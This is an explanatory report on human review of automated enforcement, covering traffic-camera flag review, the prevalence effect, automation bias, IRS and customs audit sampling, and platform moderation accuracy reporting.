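Planted test images have the best experimental support, although much of it comes from students searching for letters. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a T among L-shaped figures, with a T in one display in ten. The researchers then scattered 50 extra displays among 250 ordinary ones. Each extra display contained a T, and a message afterwards pointed it out. With these additions, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and they almost never reported a T that wasn't there. A further experiment suggested that the extra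 Ts helped by making Ts seem more common, and that the messages mattered less.

When students searched for both T and O but the planted displays contained only one of these letters, they got better at finding only that letter. A camera programme that planted only images of phones held to the ear would therefore probably not make its reviewers better at finding phones in laps. The experiment also used many planted displays. At the same rate, a programme with 40,000 flagged images a week would need to plant 8,000 more.

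Airports in many countries already plant known cases using Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells the screener afterwards. They use it mainly to train screeners and to find those who need more training. It requires good records. In 2016 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that incomplete and unreliable data limited how the US airport security agency could use its screeners' results. Evans and colleagues suggest planting known cases in clinics for a similar purpose. A test of camera reviewers would need planted false alarms as well as planted offences, because only false alarms show how often reviewers approve a wrong flag.

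There is less agreement about double review. Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which a second searcher reduced the prevalence effect and another in which one didn't. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven attempted remedies, including pairs who searched together. Only bursts of common targets with feedback helped people find more rare ones, and those bursts also made people report more targets that weren't there. Pairs who work together aren't independent, so their failure is weak evidence about separate reviews like Victoria's. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* directly compared double screening with planted cases, and screeners found no more cancers with planted cases than with double screening.

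Hiding the model's output should reduce automation bias, but it also removes useful help. The inexperienced readers in the aneurysm experiment found every aneurysm with the software but only 69 per cent without it. Hiding the output is also difficult for cameras, because case reviewers see only images that the software has flagged. To hide it, the programme would have to mix in unflagged images. These could also serve as a random audit, but they would make offences even rarer in the queue, so the programme might need to plant offences to compensate.

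A compromise is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the software's. Kahn and colleagues used this order but did not compare it with showing the software's answer first, so we can't tell from their results whether it helps.

Adjudication, in which a third person settles disagreements, mostly protects real offences from wrongful rejection. Suppose two reviewers each independently reject 10 per cent of real offences and accept 5 per cent of false alarms. If both must accept a case, 81 per cent of real offences and 0.25 per cent of false alarms go ahead. If an equally accurate adjudicator settles disagreements, those figures rise to 97 per cent and 0.73 per cent. A department mainly worried about wrong fines could reject every disputed case and use the adjudicator's answers only as training labels. There is little evidence on adjudication by itself. In *Reader bias in breast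 cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had radiologists discuss cases until they reached a consensus both with and without AI, so the design tests the effect of the AI, not of the discussion.

Rotation has the weakest support. American airport screeners could spend at most 30 minutes at a time on X-ray images, but Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) wrote that nobody was sure where the limit came from, and set out a plan to test it. Pay may help in some cases. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when some targets earned larger rewards than others, although prevalence had a stronger effect than reward.

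### How giving feedback affects trust

Correcting a model may also change how people see it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) tested this in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*. Their 153 online participants each looked at 90 pictures in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces, and said whether each result was right. In half of the conditions, participants also fixed the boxes, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from their corrections between rounds.

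In reality the researchers had drawn every box by hand. The system's accuracy rose from 70 to 90 per cent over three rounds, fell from 90 to 70, or stayed at 80, so every participant saw 18 wrong results in total. Whether or not the system improved, participants who made corrections trusted it less and gave lower estimates of its accuracy than those who didn't, though the differences were fairly small. The researchers suspect that fixing an error makes it easier to remember.

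This means that reviewers' general opinion of a camera programme's software is poor evidence of whether retraining worked. Asking them whether accuracy has risen or fallen may be more useful, since participants in both groups could usually tell. Lower trust could improve the labels if it made reviewers question more flags, as the sceptical workers did in Beck's experiment, but it could also lead them to reject real offences.

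### How far the results apply to paid reviewers

Studies have found the prevalence effect among working professionals, most convincingly in Evans's study in a clinic. But laboratory experiments that give feedback after every image probably exaggerate the effect, because paid reviewers seldom learn immediately whether they were right.

Automation bias is less certain to carry over. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all tested experts on their own kind of work, while five of the other nine tested online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker in the studies that found the bias in experts doing familiar work. Dratsch's study of radiologists is a partial exception, but *Augmentation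 or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions against applying its results directly to practice because the AI system was simulated.

Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Most flagged cases in Queensland and Victoria don't end in a fine, so the first reviewers have little reason to trust a flag. If retraining made the model much more precise, reviewers would see fewer false alarms, but they might trust flags more and accept a larger share of the false ones. Those errors would then go into the next round of training.

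In Victoria, about 141 of every 147 flagged vehicles were not fined. The contractor's reviewers had approved one of those 141 before the police rejected it. If all 141 were false alarms and the police caught every wrong approval, the reviewers together wrongly approved about 0.7 per cent of false alarms. This rough estimate is far lower than Dratsch's results might suggest, but nearly three times the rate expected from two independent reviewers who each make errors 5 per cent of the time. The real rate could be higher, because police officers may miss some wrong approvals when they see mostly genuine offences and know that other people have already approved each case.

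### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that laws often require human overseers to do something people can't do reliably. *Streamlining Software Reviews* (Menzies and Lustosa, 2024) quotes his critique and gives the example of COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. According to its manual, the algorithm can make mistakes, and staff should override it when their professional judgement differs.

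Green bases his argument on evidence of automation bias, which shows that people follow wrong advice and fail to act when a system gives no warning. Requiring human review therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will catch the errors, but it makes the algorithm look safe enough to use. He writes that such policies risk "legitimizing the use of faulty and controversial algorithms". He proposes that agencies should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and then show evidence that the planned oversight works. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which aims to keep overseers aware of automation bias, is open to the same criticism, since awareness of a bias may not be enough to overcome it.

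The case for human review is that reviewers can prevent many errors even though they make mistakes themselves. Without them, the invented road would produce 320 wrong fines for every 80 correct ones. One reviewer who wrongly accepted 5 per cent of false alarms would reduce the 320 to 16, and a second, independent reviewer with the same error rate would reduce it to about one. Reviewers can also apply rules that aren't built into the software, and drivers who complain can get an answer from a person.

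Camera review is also easier than some of the tasks behind Green's argument. A reviewer can often see whether the object in a driver's hand is a phone, while nobody can see whether a defendant will reoffend. Green's objection is stronger when a department cites human review as a reason not to measure the software's accuracy, or assumes that reviewers' labels are accurate enough for training. Reviewers do miss some errors, as with the scratched ear in Athens.

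A department could fairly easily collect the evidence Green demands. It could plant 400 pictures of wallets and empty hands in the review queue, block them from producing fines, and count the approvals. If reviewers approved 20, their error rate would be 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 3 to 7 per cent. Recording which reviewers approved each picture would also show whether their errors were independent.

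## Long-running loops in tax, customs and content moderation

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) trains one of its main audit models only on tax returns that it picked at random. It excludes returns that the model selected, which is the opposite of retraining a camera system on reviewers' decisions about the images it flagged. Customs offices and online platforms have also fed the results of human checks back into models for years. Some of the evidence comes from systems in use, but most comparisons between policies come from replaying old records, which can't show how people would react to a new policy.

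### Two kinds of tax audit

The IRS runs operational audits to collect unpaid tax and research audits to find out how much people under-report. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes both. Operational audits usually examine a few issues on returns that look risky. Research audits go through a return almost line by line. The IRS selects about 15,000 returns a year for research audits by grouping taxpayers according to income and the tax credits they claim, then drawing at random from each group. Research audits made up about 2 per cent of audited returns for tax year 2014, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024).

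The IRS uses the research audits to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay, which it put at US$441 billion. It also uses them to train the Discriminant Function system, a model that scores returns by how likely an audit is to change them significantly. A high score makes an operational audit more likely, but the IRS doesn't train the model on the results of operational audits. A type of evasion that the model scores too low can therefore still appear in the next year's training data.

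This protection has drawbacks. To get it, the IRS discards most of its labels, and Henderson and colleagues found in a replay of past audits that a model did better when it also learned from returns chosen for their risk. Research audits also burden many honest taxpayers, and the IRS has been under pressure to do fewer of them.

### Collecting revenue and measuring evasion with the same audits

Henderson and colleagues, three of whom worked at the IRS, tested whether one set of audits could do both jobs. They used the research audits from 2006 to 2014, with 500 pieces of information from each return, to simulate a small tax system in which they knew the correct result for every return. Each year they used a selection method to choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns to audit, and a year later they retrained its model on the results. They repeated the exercise 20 times with different subsets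 of returns.

The simplest policy, called greedy, audits the 600 returns with the highest predicted underpayments. The researchers' own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, mixes risk with chance:

1. A model predicts how much extra tax each audit would find.
2. A formula turns the predictions into risk scores. One setting controls how strongly the scores favour the riskiest returns.
3. The method groups returns with similar scores. It draws a group, with riskier groups more likely to come up, and then picks a return at random within it.
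4. To estimate average underpayment across all returns, it weights each result by the inverse of that return's chance of selection.

The last step is the same weighting that gives each image in a 1 per cent audit a weight of 100. In the table, bias is how far the average estimate was from the truth, and spread is the standard deviation of the estimates across runs. An audit that found less than $200 counts as "no change".

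| Method | Extra tax found | Bias | Spread | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 600 at random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Greedy | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Greedy with 10% random audits | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, higher revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, lower spread | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Greedy selection found the most tax, though its lead over the other risk-based methods was within the margin of error. Adaptive Bin Sampling found 5 to 7 per cent less and almost eliminated the bias, but its estimates were very noisy. The typical error, counting both bias and noise, was about 19 per cent for greedy selection, 25 or 31 per cent for Adaptive Bin Sampling, and about 10 per cent for greedy selection with some random audits.

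The argument for the unbiased method is that averaging several years of estimates reduces noise but doesn't remove bias, which is hard to notice. The IRS also treats unbiased estimates as a policy priority. A camera programme without that obligation might reasonably prefer the option in the third row.

Greedy selection did not get steadily worse here, although the theory of selective labels suggests it might. Henderson and colleagues think its prediction errors and yearly changes in the returns led it to select unfamiliar cases by accident. All the methods also began with two years of random audits, a better start than most programmes get. They warn that accidental exploration may not be enough in a larger population. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), on insurance claims, shows that always investigating the likeliest fraud can prevent a model from learning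 the true pattern.

In 2022 the IRS was incorporating this and related research into its audit selection. The paper's results all come from the replay, so they don't show whether real audits improved.

### A disparity that more corrections would not fix

Elzayn and colleagues studied the audit system in use, analysing about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for tax year 2014. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They calculated that Black taxpayers were between 2.9 and 4.7 times as likely to be audited as other taxpayers.

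To find out why, the researchers needed to know who had under-reported among people the IRS had not chosen to audit. They used data from nearly 72,000 random audits. They concentrated on people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, because the disparity was large within this group, and simulated different rules for choosing whom to audit.

A rule targeting wrongly claimed refundable credits, which can be paid even to people who owe no tax, selected Black claimants more often than others, while a rule targeting the largest total underpayment selected them less often. The largest underpayments came from claimants who had hidden business income, who were disproportionately not Black. The IRS has said publicly that its main programme for auditing credit claimants is designed to find wrongly claimed credits.

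Better labels could make such a model more accurate at finding credit errors without removing most of the disparity, because much of the disparity comes from the choice of what the model looks for. The same could happen with cameras. If a department judged its software by the share of flagged cases that end in a fine, that measure would favour offences that show up clearly in photographs over the most dangerous ones.

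Elzayn and colleagues also describe a weakness in the labels. The IRS conducts about 70 per cent of its audits by post, and if a taxpayer doesn't reply in time, it generally disallows the claim. The record then shows an error, even if the taxpayer was entitled to the money. A traffic fine paid without complaint is similarly weak evidence of an offence.

### Why 15,000 random checks go further in tax

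A random check takes much less work for camera enforcement than for tax. An auditor can judge a rejected image in seconds, and the driver doesn't have to find receipts as a taxpayer might. It is also often easier to establish the correct answer from an image. Even a line-by-line tax audit can miss hidden income, so the IRS adjusts its estimates to allow for this.

But missed phone offences may be far rarer than tax errors. About 47 per cent of the random audits in Henderson's replay found at least $200, so 15,000 audits would produce roughly 7,000 useful examples. (The sample includes extra returns from some groups, so 47 per cent isn't the share of all taxpayers who under-report.) If 1 rejected image in 10,000 contains an offence, 15,000 random checks would find one or two. It would take far more checks to learn as much about the offences cameras miss, even if each check costs almost nothing.

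Some taxpayers and drivers try to evade detection. The IRS keeps its selection rules secret so that taxpayers can't adjust their returns to avoid an audit. A random audit of camera images doesn't need secret rules, because drivers can't reduce their chance of selection by holding their phones lower, although doing so can still make the offence harder for the auditor to see.

### Customs offices that inspect only the riskiest shipments

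Most customs offices inspect only a small share of imports, perhaps 1 to 5 per cent, and many choose a few of those shipments at random. Researchers in South Korea worked with the World Customs Organization on DATE, a model that predicts which shipments are fraudulent and how much extra tax an inspection would raise. The Asia Business Daily (2020) reported that a live pilot had detected fraud about 40 times more efficiently than inspecting everything. Inspecting everything is a weak baseline for a model that selects shipments, and the figure doesn't show whether the model improved with use. During the pilot, the developers found that changes in trade could make the model perform much worse.

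They then simulated a customs office using several years of import records from three African countries, labelled M, N and T. Officers there had inspected nearly every shipment, so the records included results for shipments that a model would not have selected for inspection. The simulated office inspected every shipment at first, reduced this to 10 per cent over a few weeks, and retrained the model every week.

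One policy inspected only the shipments that DATE ranked as riskiest. The others reserved a tenth of inspections for exploration, choosing shipments either at random or for being varied and having uncertain model predictions. Each score below is the revenue collected as a share of the maximum possible from the same number of inspections, averaged over the final 13 weeks.

| Country | Fraud rate | Riskiest only | 10% random | 10% uncertain and varied |
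|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, 2013–2016 | 1.6% | 59.6% | 61.5% | 61.8% |
| N, 2013–2017 | 4.1% | 83.2% | 84.0% | 84.5% |
| T, 2015–2019 | 8.2% | 15.6% | 56.7% | 57.7% |

In countries M and N the reserve made little difference. In country T the riskiest-only policy collapsed, even though the office kept retraining the model on more data. Its 410,949 inspections covered shipments from only 1,392 importers. A policy with a 10 per cent reserve covered the same number of shipments but thousands more importers. By the end it had led to the discovery of about 115,000 frauds, compared with 48,000 under the riskiest-only policy, and brought in more than three times as much revenue.

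One importer in country T made 59 shipments between January 2015 and August 2017. Eight were fraudulent, and the simulated office had inspected none of them. An exploratory inspection then caught a fraud, and the retrained model caught later ones, including one worth almost $2,400 in extra tax. The riskiest-only policy found none of this importer's frauds.

Exploration had an immediate cost. In country T, exploratory inspections found fraud about 6 per cent of the time and raised about $180 each, while the same policy's other inspections found it about 30 per cent of the time and raised about $1,400 each. The better choices that followed repaid this cost many times over, but they might not over a shorter period. On an artificial dataset covering one year, inspecting only the riskiest cases scored 30.3 per cent, while policies that reserved some inspections for exploration scored between 28.7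 and 29.2 per cent.

The best size for the reserve also varied. In a test at week 120, it was 1 per cent of inspections in country M and 30 per cent in country T. Random inspections alone scored only 8 to 11 per cent, so a customs office still needs to focus most of its effort on risky shipments.

Choosing uncertain shipments was at most 1 point better than choosing at random. For a camera programme, that small gain probably wouldn't justify giving up a random sample, which can also measure recall.

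Exploration might help camera enforcement less than it helped customs in country T. Customs records identify the importer, so catching one fraud helps the model recognise the same trader's later shipments. Camera software judges each picture separately, so finding a phone in one driver's lap helps it only with pictures that look similar. But checking a rejected image rarely means letting another offender go.

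The replay also can't show how importers would have behaved under these policies, because they had traded in countries that inspected almost every shipment. If they had known officers would inspect only a tenth of shipments, they might have cheated more often or copied the habits of importers the model rated low-risk.

### How OpenAI found rare kinds of abuse

Online platforms have more human decisions to learn from than any camera programme. Engineers can use a post as a training example of a violation if a moderator confirms that it breaks the rules, or as a harmless example if a user wins an appeal. Training only on these decisions would leave out harmful posts that nobody flagged.

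*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI dealt with this when it built a filter for sexual, hateful, violent and other unwanted text. The engineers drew a large random sample of live traffic and scored it with the latest version of the filter. They then had people label some messages chosen at random from the sample, some with high scores, and some with scores close to 0.5, where the filter was least certain.

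An experiment began with 6,000 labelled public examples and added about 2,000 messages in each of three rounds. Unwanted content made up 3.4 per cent of the messages chosen at random and about 40 per cent of those chosen with the mixed method. The difference mattered most for rare categories. Hateful messages that called for violence made up 0.03 per cent of the random selection, or less than one message per round, compared with 0.67 per cent, or about 13 messages per round, with the mixed method.

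The filter improved more with the mixed method in every category, and the researchers report gains of up to tenfold in rare ones. These gains are hard to measure precisely because the test set contained about 5,500 messages from live traffic, and a random set of that size would include only one or two violent threats. If the engineers added more threats, the test set no longer matched ordinary traffic.

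The mixed method resembles checking camera images near the threshold as well as a few at random. Two of its three parts depend on the current filter's scores, so abuse that the filter scores as clearly harmless can be selected only by the random part. That part is easy to cut because it produces few useful examples.

OpenAI also had to check the work of the people who labelled the messages. Markov and colleagues found that rechecking random labels was a poor use of time, because nearly all the messages were harmless, so agreement was high even when the labelling was poor. For each category, they rechecked ten messages that people had labelled as unwanted and ten that the filter had scored above 50 per cent. The second group can reveal abuse that the labellers overlooked, unless the filter missed it too.

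Another of their checks would suit a camera programme's archive of confirmed offences. The engineers split the training data in half, trained a model on each half, and had each model score the other half. They then rechecked some of the examples where the model disagreed with the human label. If more than 30 per cent of the rechecked labels were wrong, people relabelled all the disputed examples. In a camera archive, this check could find an occasional wallet labelled as a phone, but not if reviewers had made the same mistake throughout both halves.

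Artificial examples that people had checked helped OpenAI's filter where real ones remained scarce, but adding many unchecked ones made it worse. This is fairly good support for using staged photographs of phones in laps, as long as they are realistic and correctly labelled. But the filter also struggled with deliberate misspellings, and staged photographs may similarly not show how drivers will hide their phones.

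### Published recall, and how to read it

The EU's Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms to publish the precision and recall of their automated moderation, figures that camera programmes don't publish. The requirement applies through standard templates for reports covering the second half of 2025 onwards. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first set from eight platforms.

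The three measures can be used to work out what sort of content a platform tested. If π is the share of tested posts that break the rules, then:

1 − accuracy = π × (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision)

The right-hand side is the sum of the misses and the false alarms. The last column of the table gives the value of π that solves this equation, assuming each platform calculated all three measures from the same posts.

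| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
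| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

TikTok's figures fit a test in which nearly every post broke the rules. Far fewer ordinary posts do, so TikTok may have tested mainly posts that had already been flagged. Recall measured that way is a poor guide to how many unnoticed violations the software misses, just as case reviews would give the cameras an apparent recall of 100 per cent. Facebook's much lower recall may be due to a harder test rather than worse software.

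YouTube's figures imply that its system was almost exactly as accurate as one that never flagged anything would have been. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of decisions. Some platforms may have averaged results from different countries or types of content, in which case the equation wouldn't hold. Readers can't compare the results unless the reports explain how each platform chose its sample.

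Trujillo and colleagues found other reasons for caution. YouTube's report listed about 30 million actions it took on its own initiative against user content, but the EU's public database contained only 170,000 of them. X reported to the database that it had made nearly all its decisions without automation, even though it usually made them on the day the content appeared.

An automated system with high precision can still make many mistakes. Shopifreaks (2026) reported that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1 per cent of them without human review. If precision stayed at 97.6 per cent, more than 2 million of those automated removals were wrong. TikTok had also cut its human moderators for the EU by about 41 per cent since October 2024, which leaves fewer people to find such mistakes.

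### How Meta reduced its mistakes

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75 per cent since it began trying to reduce wrongful removals. Global Dating Insights reported that by the third quarter of 2025 precision was above 90 per cent on Facebook and 87 per cent on Instagram.

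The fall in Meta's mistakes was observed in use, but it isn't good evidence that the models learned from their errors. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would allow more speech, and its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) links the continuing fall to "more targeted deployment of automated systems". A camera department could get a similar result by raising its threshold. Social Media Today argued that Meta's approach left more harmful content online, citing a fall in the amount its systems found on their own.

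Meta has better evidence on that point than most camera programmes, because it estimates the prevalence of violations from human-labelled samples of content. It reported that prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation in late 2025. That counts against the criticism, though the rules may now allow posts that they once prohibited.

Changes in how reviewers label samples can also make the estimates misleading. On Instagram, the estimated prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.09–0.11 per cent. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changes to the review process. If a camera programme trained its auditors better, its estimated miss rate could similarly rise by half with no change in the software. To tell whether the software or the auditing had changed, the programme could have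 the newly trained auditors relabel some older images, if the law let it keep them.

Meta also plans to use AI to help measure prevalence. This would make larger samples practical, but the measuring model might miss the same posts as the enforcement models, so its estimates would need the kind of human correction used in prediction-powered inference.

The clearest improvement in both kinds of error came from new systems. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that AI systems for detecting adult sexual solicitation caught more than twice as much violating content as human reviewers, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. Meta made this comparison itself, and it tests replacing reviewers with a model, not using their corrections to improve one. If the result holds more widely, it will be harder to defend the assumption that human labels are correct.

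### Appeals on platforms

Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reports that platforms reversed about 30 per cent of the 165 million moderation decisions that users in the EU contested through the platforms' internal systems. As with traffic fines, this rate covers only contested decisions. It is compatible with the platforms' claims of over 90 per cent precision if people whose posts were wrongly removed were much more likely to appeal than those whose posts were rightly removed.

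The nearly 50 million reversals could supply many training examples, though some, like many cancelled fines, may not involve a misreading by the software. The right label is also harder to settle for a post than for a traffic image. People who have all the facts can still disagree about whether a joke is hateful, but they can usually agree on whether a clear picture shows a phone.

Unlike appeals in camera programmes, some platform appeals can also reveal cases the software missed. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) explains that this independent body accepts disputes about potentially harmful content that a platform left up, as well as content that it removed. A successful complaint about content left up gives engineers an example their software failed to act on. It doesn't show how many others there are, because people complain only about posts they see.
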